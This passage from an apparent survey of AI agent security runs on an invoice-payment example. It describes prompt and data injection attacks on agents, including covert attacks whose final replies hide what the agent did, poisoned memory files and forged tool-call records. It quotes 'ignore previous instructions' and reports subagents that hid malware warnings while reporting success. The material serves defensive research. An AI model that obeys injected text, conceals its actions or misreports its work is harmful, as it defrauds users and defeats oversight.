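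Some of the newer models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned tool descriptions resisted almost every attack, but those attacks came from published techniques. If an attack's wording matters as much for new models as it did for gpt-4o, a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks could make a model look safer than it is.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Suppose attack A succeeds and the agent forwards the mailbox. If the agent then stops and tells the user what it did, the user at least knows to raise the alarm. But if it goes on to pay Acme and reports only the payment, the user gets the message they expected, with no sign of the attack.

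Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, counted these outcomes separately. They used *AgentDojo*, the test environment described earlier, with four models and 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each successful attack, GPT-4o read the agent's final reply and labelled the attack overt if the reply disclosed the attacker's action and covert if it did not. They checked GPT-4o's labels against another model's and against human labels, and found good agreement, though people did not check every defence condition.

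The study began with 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. In 70.9% of the overt cases, where the final reply mentioned the attacker's action, the agent had gone straight from that action to the reply. In 67.7% of the covert cases, where the reply didn't mention it, the agent had first gone back to work on the user's task. The study's explanation is that the final reply tends to summarise whatever the agent did last. This explanation is incomplete, because in about a third of the covert cases the agent also went straight from the attacker's action to its reply.

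An attacker can take advantage of the pattern by telling the agent to finish the user's task afterwards. Lee and colleagues built such an attack, which also presents the injected text as a follow-up request from the user. With no defence in place, it gave these results:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded covertly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8% | 38.5% |
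| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 23.8% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, an older attack called ChatInject succeeded almost as often, in 32.1% of cases, but its covert rate was only 2.6%. Adding the instruction to return to the user's task raised that rate to 26.3%. The addition also made attacks more likely to succeed. On Qwen3-235B, it raised the success rate of a bare instruction from about 3% to about 23%.

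These models are also no longer current, and the tests covered only single requests. A user might notice the attack later in a longer conversation, or immediately if the agent displays each step as it works. Still, an agent's account of what it did is poor evidence that it did nothing else. The record of its tool calls would show the forwarded mailbox even if the final reply didn't mention it.

### Text that outlasts the conversation

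The attacker's email normally leaves the context when the conversation ends, but its effect can last longer if the agent saves part of it.

Many agents keep notes between sessions. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, a framework for agents that run continuously and talk to people by email and chat. Several text files hold the agent's operating instructions, its persona and a profile of its user. The program puts these files into the context on every turn, and the agent can edit all of them, including its own instructions. If an injected email persuades the agent to add a line to one of these files, the model will read that line in every later session, even after the user has deleted the email, and the line will no longer look like something a stranger wrote.

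One of these files is called `AGENTS.md`, a name coding agents also use for instruction files. An attacker who can place a file with that name where an agent will read it doesn't need to persuade the agent to write anything. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* that agents have run malware because of text planted in an `AGENTS.md` file.

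In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) showed how an outsider can keep control of an agent's memory. They gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, and researchers then tried to make the agents misbehave. One researcher suggested to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, that they write a "constitution" together for running a Discord server. Ash saved a link in its memory file to the document, which was on a public web page that the researcher could edit.

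The researcher later added "holidays" to the document, each with its own rules. On one, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. When the researcher reminded it to check which day it was, Ash emailed another agent, trying to manipulate it into shutting down. The researcher then added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, and Ash removed people from the server. Ash also shared the link with other agents unprompted, which could have spread the attacker's influence.

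Comparing Ash's memory file with an earlier copy would not have revealed the new rules, because the file contained only a link, which never changed. Tool descriptions have the same weakness when a server changes them after a user approves them. A safer design would save a copy of the approved text, or record who can edit the linked document and treat it as untrusted.

This was a single case, and the researcher had to prompt Ash before it acted on the new rules. In the same study, another researcher tried to get an agent to follow or pass on openly malicious instructions, using encoded text, a picture of written commands, fake configuration settings and fake administrator tags. The agent refused all of them. As in Rahman and Kim's experiment, the request that worked looked like ordinary business.

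### What attackers are doing so far

Much of the public evidence, including the 2025 workplace email and the Ash case, comes from researchers attacking systems to expose their weaknesses. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four more demonstrations in about ten days of July 2026, one of them involving poisoned memory. Not all of these were prompt injections. In one, a browser extension could forge the user's clicks and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email, because the Claude extension never checked whether a click was real.

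Criminals have started to use indirect injection too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings and hid text for AI agents in parts of the page that people don't see.

One site posed as the documentation for a Python library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay in cryptocurrency. As with the workplace email, the instruction looked plausible, since software often does require a paid key. The scam also targeted human developers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

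Zscaler then tested its own agent on both sites with 26 models. Four models made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but only when they didn't have the real one for comparison. The tests ran in a sandbox, so they measure the models' vulnerability, not the number of real victims. By August 2026, criminals were developing tools for attacks of this kind, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

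Injections are rare across the public web, and most are not aimed at theft. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators wrote about four fifths of these injections themselves.

With two further sources, the researchers collected 15,387 injections in all and sorted them by purpose, sometimes giving one injection more than one label:

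- 8,894 tried to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense such as random numbers.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 tried to expose visitors that were AI systems, for example by asking them to include a certain word in a form.
- 1,521 promoted a product, a website or a person.
- 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts.

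Khodayari and colleagues also tested such injections in 5,200 trials that asked 13 models to summarise web pages. Compliance peaked at 8% among smaller models that read the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and found much the same mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages carried instructions to steal data or delete files, mostly crude ones that looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a low base.

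Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint. Neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Shared wording is weak evidence of this by itself, since Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, which included thousands of defensive ones.

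The scans by Google and by Khodayari and colleagues probably miss the kind of attack that now works best. Both began by searching for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a request that reads like office work may not contain. Both also covered only public pages. OpenAI, which sees attacks on its own product, reports that they most often try to make ChatGPT send private information from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says the model refuses in most of the cases the company knows of.

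## Checking whether a tool result is true

In attack B, the forged invoice contains no instructions, so a defence against injected instructions won't catch it. To stop the payment, the agent or the program around it has to find out that the account number is false.

Tool results can be wrong with or without an attacker. A tool may fail and return an error, as when the mail server times out, or fail silently and return something well formed but incomplete or wrong. A tool that works perfectly may still return stale or mistaken data, such as the number of an account that Acme closed last year, or data that an adversary chose, as in attack B. Checks that catch honest mistakes can miss adversarial data, because an adversary who knows the checks picks a value that will pass.

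### Failures without an error message

*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns a result that falls short of what the task needs, with nothing to alert the agent or the user. In the paper's example, a database holds 10,000 matching records, the tool returns the first 1,000, and the agent reports them as "the records". The researchers confirmed 91 such failures in 15 scientific databases that agents reach through a shared toolkit. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. In 77 cases, the fault was in the database's programming interface or in the code that connects the agent to it. The researchers looked for faults that the documentation hinted at, so the count isn't a failure rate for tools in general.

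A model can also turn a silent failure into a convincing but false report. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant agent in which a logging bug saved a web server's error page where the agent expected source material. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the agent sent it to the user as a routine digest. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that had gone unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system had 4,286 automated tests, yet a person reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures. That percentage may differ in other systems, because the study covered only one system with one operator.

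### Whether models notice wrong results

In an early experiment, *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gave five models 300 short, generated arithmetic problems, with a wrong answer presented as the calculator's output. Each wrong answer had a changed digit, magnitude or sign. The models often copied it and made up a justification. Some did far worse than without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped a lot, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step.

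But those models could do the arithmetic themselves. An agent usually calls a tool because the model doesn't know the answer.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, put faults into 400 longer tasks and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each faulty tool returned either an error or a wrong value, such as a negative stock count. Some faults cleared after one call and others persisted. An agent recovered if it retried successfully, found another route or correctly gave up on an impossible task. With a prompt that warned of tool failures and suggested ways to recover, the average recovery rates were:

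| | Fault clears after one call | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 81% | 38% |
| Tool returns a wrong value | 28% | 18% |

The warning made a large difference to some models. When tools returned a wrong value once, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 7% of tasks without the warning and 43% with it. It completed about 70% when nothing went wrong.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked, so they may have flagged some of the wrong values by chance. Kraishan then gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a vaguer reminder to check, after every call, whether the result was what they expected, and detection barely changed. Kraishan suggests that noticing an error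 in the middle of a task is harder than judging a single output on request, as Sun and colleagues' models did. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families.

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most controlled comparison, using nine e-commerce workflows already in commercial use. They stopped recorded runs at 167 points and had ten models each continue from there three times, once with the correct value, once with a plausible wrong one and once with an error instead of a value. The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the error and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. They noticed the wrong value in only 21% to 34% of runs. With the wrong value, even the best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, kept barely half of its normal success rate.

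In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a faulty profile tool lists a user's interest as "blockchain". The user mostly watches videos about local football, and the only connection is one video that mentions fan tokens that run on a blockchain. The label looks fine unless the model compares it with the viewing history. Models noticed a wrong number 34% of the time but a category that was too broad or too narrow only 10% of the time. The researchers left stale values out of the test because the agent would have needed older or dated evidence to recognise one.

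The attacker's account number is even harder to detect. A negative stock count is impossible and "blockchain" is at least odd, but one account number looks as likely as another. However well a model reasons, it has nothing to compare the number with if it has never seen Acme's real one.

### False data disguised as trusted data

A careful agent might at least check who sent the invoice. In the email tool's output, the mail service fills in the field for the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can make a model mistake untrusted text for trusted data, such as a sender's address, the identifier of a button or the record of an earlier tool call. This attack is called agent data injection.

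In one example, the body of the attacker's email contains text laid out like a second email record with a different sender. Ordinary code reads this as one email from the attacker, but the model may read it as two, one of them from someone the user trusts. Tools normally mark quotation marks inside the body so that other programs don't mistake them for the end of a field, but this does little to keep a model from making that mistake. GPT-5.2 returned the attacker's data in 41.8% of tests with marked quotation marks, and in 38.8% when dollar signs replaced them.

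The attack worked on real products. A fake "Read More" button in a product review carried the identifier of the shop's "Buy Now" button, so web agents that tried to read more reviews bought the product. For coding agents, the researchers put a fake tool call and its result into the description of a proposed code change. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI treated the harmless code in the fake result as the change they had to review, then merged the actual, malicious change. An attacker can therefore forge evidence that a check took place. The program should keep its own record of which checks ran rather than rely on the model's reading of the conversation.

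Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to *AgentDojo* and ran them against GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's ordinary instruction injections. A detector built for injected instructions flagged none of the 108. Adding random characters that an attacker can't predict to the field names cut the success rate to 28.7% and barely affected ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list, such as an extra transaction that the agent then included in a total. Only strict tracking of where each value came from stopped every attack, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

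The invoice agent is safer if ordinary code compares the sender field with Acme's known address. This check catches an email from a stranger's address, but not one from a thief who has broken into Acme's mail system.

### What each check can establish

Before any payment, the program around the agent could run checks like these:

```
invoice = extract_fields(attachment)
require(matches_schema(invoice))
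require(valid_check_digits(invoice.account))
require(sum(invoice.lines) == invoice.total)

record = supplier_register.get("Acme")
require(invoice.account == record.account)
```

A competent forgery passes every line except the last.

**Schema and type validation** checks that a result has the expected fields and that each holds the right kind of value. It would catch an error page returned in place of an invoice, but an invoice with an attacker's account number would pass because the number is a string of the right length.

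**Range and consistency rules** test whether the values are possible and fit together. For example, the lines of an invoice should add up to its total. An international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits. To test them, a program moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number (A is 10, B is 11 and so on) and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. This catches any single mistyped digit, but if an attacker substitutes the number of another real account, it passes because its check digits are valid.

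*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules of this type, such as "a price is always positive", from fault-free runs. In the main test environment, the rules caught 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results. An earlier version that checked only the schema caught 55% and wrongly flagged 18%. Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested the rules on faults based on Wu's incidents, written by someone who hadn't seen the rules. The rules caught 83% of the faults in structured values, but only 22% of those inside plausible text.

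When a result broke a rule, the monitor attached a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use. This raised the completion rate on a set of hard, faulty tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a later experiment, the gain disappeared when the researchers kept the warning but removed the list.

**Re-running a call** can expose a temporary fault if the call should return the same answer each time. If the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but they may also agree because the fault persisted. In 147 of Zhang and colleagues' runs with a wrong value, the agent called the original tool again, and 87 of those runs ended up with the correct value. They could recover this way only because the researchers had made sure the second call would reach clean data. If the invoice agent downloads the attachment again, it gets the same forgery. Re-running is also safe only for calls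 that read data, since repeating a payment could pay Acme twice.

**Comparison with an independent source** is the check that exposes the forged account number. The source could be the supplier record the user's company made when it first dealt with Acme. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because Acme may have changed banks. Someone should ask Acme by calling a phone number already on file, since the attacker may have written the one on the invoice.

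A **digital signature** shows which key signed a document and that nobody has altered the document since. If the program accepts only invoices signed with Acme's known key, it will reject a stranger's forgery. But a signature remains valid after the data goes out of date, so the program also needs to check the date or ask for a fresh copy.

**Reading back after a write** shows whether an action had the effect the agent requested. After a payment, the program fetches the latest transactions from the bank and compares the amount and recipient with the original call. This matters most after a timeout, when the payment may have gone through and retrying without checking could pay twice. The confirmation should come from the bank's records, because a faulty payment tool could report success both times. Reading back can't expose attack B, because the bank's records will match the payment the agent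 requested.

Having a second model review a payment is a poor substitute for checking the supplier record. *SPILLWAY*, a defence by Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), allows a payment if the user named the account or a trusted tool returned it in a structured field, and has a model review some of the payments it refuses. In one of their tests, the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill", and the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. To prevent this, the researchers added fixed rules that remove claims that a payee's account has changed and hide the removed account numbers from the reviewing model.

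### Passing on only the fields a task needs

In tool-result parsing, the agent receives extracted data instead of the raw result. Before each call, Yu and colleagues have a model specify what data the task needs, what format it should have and what logical limits it should meet. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that fits. The invoice agent would receive an amount and an account number, and parsing would normally remove the instruction in attack A along with the rest of the email.

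Some tasks need a long text, such as an email to summarise. For these, the researchers added a step called CheckTool, which gives the text to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, a model removes the passage that prompted the call. The table shows the combined method against the most successful of three standard attacks in *AgentDojo*:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the method | Tasks completed when not under attack, without → with the method |
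|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% → 0.0% | 49.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

The method stopped nearly all of these attacks, but the agents failed between a fifth and almost half of the ordinary tasks they could otherwise complete. With parsing alone, Qwen3 32B completed 63.9%. The attacks were fixed texts that nobody had adapted to get past the parser.

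Parsing doesn't stop attack B, because the false account number is in a field the task needs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar case, in which a user asks the agent to pay "Doctor John" and the agent finds text that gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format, and the agent calls only the tools the task requires.

The parser is also a model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can try to fool it directly. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a related design in which a separate model without tools extracts the values. With CaMeL's data tracking switched off, 25.0% of their data injections still succeeded, because fake records led that model to extract the wrong values.

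### When two sources count as one

Suppose the agent finds the same account number on the invoice and in an email from the previous day announcing Acme's new bank details. Because the attacker sent both, the match doesn't show that the account belongs to Acme.

Probability theory shows why the agreement is worthless. Let T mean that the number is Acme's and F that it isn't, and let A and B mean that the first and second source give this number. Then:

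```
P(T | A, B)     P(T)     P(A | T)     P(B | A, T)
-----------  =  ----  ×  --------  ×  -----------
P(F | A, B)     P(F)     P(A | F)     P(B | A, F)
```

The last fraction is how much a match with the second source changes the odds. If the second source copies the first, it gives the same number whether that number is true or false, so both probabilities in the fraction are 1 and the odds stay the same. Suppose instead that the second source is a supplier record that contains Acme's real number 99% of the time and would match a forged one once in 10,000 cases. The fraction is 0.99 / 0.0001, so a match multiplies the odds that the number is genuine by 9,900.

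Copying is often hard to see, since two websites may take their data from the same register. A supplier record stops being independent if the agent updates it from incoming invoices, because a forged invoice that the agent accepts will then help confirm later forgeries. If an attacker is involved, the number of matching results matters less than the number of separate systems the attacker would have to control to produce them. Any change to a supplier's account number in the record should therefore need confirmation through another route.

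### How much checking an action deserves

A check is worth running when

```
p × d × L > c
```

where p is the probability that the value is wrong, d is the share of wrong values the check catches, L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong value, and c is the cost of the check, including delays and false alarms. Suppose one in 1,000 invoices is forged and comparison with the supplier record catches 90% of forgeries. For an invoice of €8,000, the check saves €7.20 on average. Looking up a record costs much less than that. A phone call may cost more, so it makes sense to keep calls for mismatches and new payees, where the probability of fraud is higher.

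The loss from acting on a false result depends mostly on whether the user can undo the action. If the agent puts a meeting on the wrong day, someone can move it, so basic validation and a read-back are usually enough. A bank transfer or a sent email is hard or impossible to recall, so the agent has to compare the result with an independent source first.

An adversary can change p. If the program compares account numbers only on invoices above €1,000, attackers will send invoices for €950. The comparison takes little compute, so the program can run it on every payment.

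Checking values early also helps. When the wrong value came early in Zhang and colleagues' workflows, agents kept 40% of their normal success rate, compared with 47% when it came late. Agents noticed the early errors more often, but those errors could affect more of the later steps.

False alarms can also do harm, even when the agent is free to ignore them. Panthi and Abdelfattah ran 114 pairs of fault-free tasks with and without their monitor. Five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it, so the warnings did not change the overall success rate.

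When a supplier is new, the agent has no record to check the account number against, and nothing in the email can establish whether the number is right. The agent should ask the user to confirm it by some means other than the email before paying.

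## Trusting other models and agents

The invoice agent might start a second model to search the inbox, exchange messages with Acme's billing agent, and reach its own underlying model through a reseller. In each case it relies on the output of a model it can't inspect.

A subagent is a model that the agent starts to do part of the task for the same user. An outside agent works for someone else, so its aims may conflict with the user's. The model that drives the agent usually runs on a provider's servers, and some developers reach it through a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers.

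| | What the agent hands over | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | A task, the data for it, and often tools with access to the user's accounts | A report on what the subagent found or did |
| Outside agent | Messages, which may contain the user's personal data | Offers, questions and requests |
| Provider or router | The entire context, plus a key that pays for the service | The text and tool calls that the program acts on |

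### Injection through a subagent's report

Suppose a mail subagent reads attack A but has no tool for sending email, so it can't forward the mailbox. It might still write in its report that the mailbox has to go to the outside address before the payment can go through. The calling agent never sees the stranger's email. It sees only a report from a subagent it started, and treats that report as its own side's work.

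Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) built attacks that exploit this weakness in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. In one, the attacker wrote a file to look like an error message, falsely claiming that the user lacked permission to view the file and had to run it as a program instead. The file-reading subagent reported this as an error, and the caller told another subagent to run the file, which gave the attacker control of the computer.

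When the attack started from a malicious web page, it succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged over models, depending on which of five set-ups was used. Older injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never ran malicious code when the user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks, depending on the set-up. In several runs, a coding subagent identified the code as malicious and wrote a warning into it, but reported success to the calling agent without passing on the warning. The calling agent then told it to run the code.

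Those experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, which are long out of date. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports lower but still substantial rates against a six-agent system: 43% for instructions in tool results and 31% for instructions in messages between agents.

The newest models do much better on known attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divided the tools in *AgentDojo*'s tasks among two to four subagents under one caller, then ran 949 attacked tasks per model. It also applied CaMeL to each agent separately. CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans an agent's actions.

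| Model | Attacked tasks that succeeded, no added defence | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attacks came from a fixed set, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero may not hold against an attacker who adapts. Claude Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, and refusing a task limits what an attacker can make the model do.

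The rates in the last column are small but important, because CaMeL is supposed to rule out such attacks. In a demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, and the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The caller and the database subagent both followed their plans, but the caller pasted the summary into its request to a notification subagent. That subagent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

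The researchers call this boundary laundering, and every attack that got past CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. They also proved that if a system has more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, and its agents can pass one tool's result to another, some user request will make an agent's plan depend on untrusted data.

Their remedy gives every call between agents two separate parts:

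```
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary}
)
```

The subagent's planning model reads `message` but never the contents of `variables`. Ordinary code tracks where each value came from and rejects any call whose `message` depends on a tool result. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded on any model.

The drop in task success depends on the model. In a second benchmark without attacks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and separating the two parts lowered it by another 3.2. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The separation also does nothing to stop attack B.

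### When subagents disagree

A caller could protect itself by asking several subagents and comparing their reports. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with 1,890 tasks. In each task, the caller had four subagents, one with a hidden harmful goal, such as carrying out the instructions in a poisoned skill. The callers included recent models such as GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, running in three agent programs.

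When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the caller still followed the risky advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The lowest figure for any combination of model and program was 48.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 reached 100%. These rates measure how often the caller followed the advice, not how often damage resulted, and Kimi-K2.6 also had one of the lowest scores for harmful outcomes.

When callers chose how many subagents to consult, they received no contradicting evidence in 73.2% of tasks. Making them consult all four reduced this to 48.8%. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction arrived before the caller's first action, and in 56.5% when it arrived afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. So a caller that collects second opinions should do so before letting any subagent change anything.

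### Agents that work for someone else

An outside agent has legitimate reasons to ask questions. A travel-booking agent needs dates and a budget, and an insurer's agent needs some medical history. An improper request is hard to recognise because it may differ from a proper one only in how much information it asks for.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measures how well assistants handle such requests. The assistant has access to a fictional user's emails, finances, health records and calendar, and arranges travel, insurance or a house purchase with an outside agent. In 611 attacks, the outside agent tries to extract private details. In another 253, it tries to sell the user something unwanted or get the assistant to misuse its tools. In one case, the user wants to schedule property viewings around personal appointments, and the estate agent's software suggests cancelling a fertility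 consultation to reduce the stress of house hunting.

Privacy attacks succeeded in up to 88% of cases and security attacks in up to 60%. Both rates were highest for GPT-5. On the travel tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed the targeted detail least often, in 27.6% of attacks.

The privacy violations in these figures vary widely in seriousness. About a third of the attacks target information that the assistant has to share in some form. For example, a home buyer's assistant can say that the buyer needs a guest room, but not that a partner's parents visit every month from Vancouver. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away too much detail of this kind in 91% to 94% of insurance and property attacks. Disclosing information irrelevant to the task is harder to excuse, and the model did that in 58% to 72% of attempts.

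Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The evidence for this is mixed, especially for security attacks. Only 10.7% of these attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, which completed about as much of its work as GPT-5 did. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to today's assistants.

### Reducing a message to a form

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, propose that the assistant should never read the outside agent's own words. Suppose Acme's billing agent sends a message saying that its bank details have changed, that the user must pay €8,000 today to avoid a fee, and that it needs the user's last three bank statements. The assistant would receive something like this:

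```json
{
  "invoice_amount": 8000,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "account": "account_1"
}
```

A model first converts the message into a set of permitted fields. Ordinary code then deletes any field that isn't on the permitted list and any value of the wrong type. It replaces names and other free text with placeholders such as `account_1` and keeps a table for restoring the real values in replies. The list has no field for bank statements or urgency, so neither reaches the assistant. An attacker may fool the first model, but the code still filters that model's output.

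A second firewall filters the user's data. Before the assistant sees a record, another model makes the record less detailed, for example by replacing a home address with a region. This model never reads the outside agent's messages, so those messages can't make it reveal more.

In *ConVerse*, the two firewalls together cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2%, and of security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%, averaged over the three kinds of task. On the travel tasks, the form alone cut the success rate of security attacks from 55.3% to 1.1%. The assistants mostly completed as much of their work as before, although Gemini 2.5 Pro completed somewhat less. A language model wrote the rules for both firewalls from sample conversations with half of the fictional users, and the rules worked nearly as well for the other half.

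The two papers share authors, so an outside test would be useful. The method also requires a subject narrow enough for a form to capture everything that matters, such as a hotel booking rather than an open-ended discussion of a software design.

As with tool-result parsing, false data in a permitted field still gets through. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the form may make fraud harder to spot, because it removes the pushy language that might raise suspicion. In about three quarters of the remaining security failures, the outside agent tried to sell a real product that the user hadn't asked for.

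### Checking one model's output with another

A caller can also have a second model review what a subagent produces. How much this helps depends on how often the reviewer is wrong and in which cases.

Suppose 5% of a subagent's outputs are wrong. The checker rejects 80% of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

```
wrong and accepted:   0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010
right and accepted:   0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855
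wrong share of accepted outputs:  0.010 / (0.010 + 0.855) ≈ 1.2%
```

The checker cuts the error rate from 5% to about 1.2%, but it rejects 13.5% of all outputs, and about 70% of the outputs it rejects are correct. The caller has to redo the rejected work or ask a person to review it.

This calculation takes for granted that the checker catches errors the subagent misses. Two copies of the same model may misread the same invoice in the same way. Suppose the checker can't see half of the subagent's errors and still catches 80% of the rest. It then rejects only 40% of the wrong outputs, and 3.4% of what it accepts is wrong. If the two models fail on exactly the same cases, the checker rejects none of the errors:

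```
0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) ≈ 5.5%
```

That is slightly worse than having no checker, because the checker still throws away some of the right outputs.

A checker from another model family, or ordinary code that compares the output with a record, is less likely to share the subagent's blind spots. Experiments by Mao and colleagues offer some indirect support for this. After a correction from a subagent of the same family, callers still preferred the risky advice in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. These figures measure which advice the callers followed, not how often the models made the same mistake.

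The text under review can also mislead the model checking it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a worse case, in which an attacker controls two agents that confirm each other's work, and the user sees a tick and a claim of independent audit. Users can infer little from the number of approvals unless they know who controls the approving agents.

### Identity and delegated authority

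Before an agent can decide how far to trust another agent, it has to know which agent it is dealing with. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a common standard for communication between agents, an agent publishes an Agent Card, which lists its name, skills and how to contact it. The publisher can sign the card, but as with tools, a signature proves who published the card, not that the agent is harmless.

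Models rely heavily on an agent's displayed identity. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, callers obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the roster correctly labeled the subagents from the caller's own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the mix of models behind them also changed in the paper's examples.

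Proving that the labels were genuine didn't help. With Minimax-M3 as the caller, the proof raised the harm score from 17.6 to 24.1 in one agent program and from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and left it almost unchanged in a third. The subagent's label was accurate, but the subagent still had a harmful goal, and the proof made its advice more persuasive. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, although the harm score rose slightly in two of the three programs.

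Authority needs its own check. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, treats authorisation and delegation as separate from whether an agent belongs in the network at all. An agent that shares the user's full login with a subagent makes every mistake by that subagent as dangerous as its own. It can instead issue a credential that covers one job:

```json
{
  "holder": "payment-subagent",
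  "issued_by": "invoice-agent",
  "action": "send_payment",
  "payee": "Acme, account from supplier register",
  "max_amount_eur": 8000,
  "max_uses": 1,
  "valid_minutes": 10
}
```

The payment service checks each request against these limits. If the subagent passes the credential on, the subagent can remove rights from it but can't add any. This applies Hardy's capabilities to agents, because the permission specifies the object it covers. A hijacked payment subagent could pay Acme too early, but it couldn't pay anyone else. The mail subagent would get a separate credential that only lets it search the inbox.

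A narrow credential protects the user only if its limits come from a trusted source. If the calling agent copies the account number from a forged invoice into the credential, the payment service will approve the transfer to the attacker. The credential also does not limit what the caller does with its own rights. In Triedman and colleagues' attack, the file-reading subagent did not need to run code itself, because its report led a more powerful agent to have the code run.

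### Whether a provider serves the model it names

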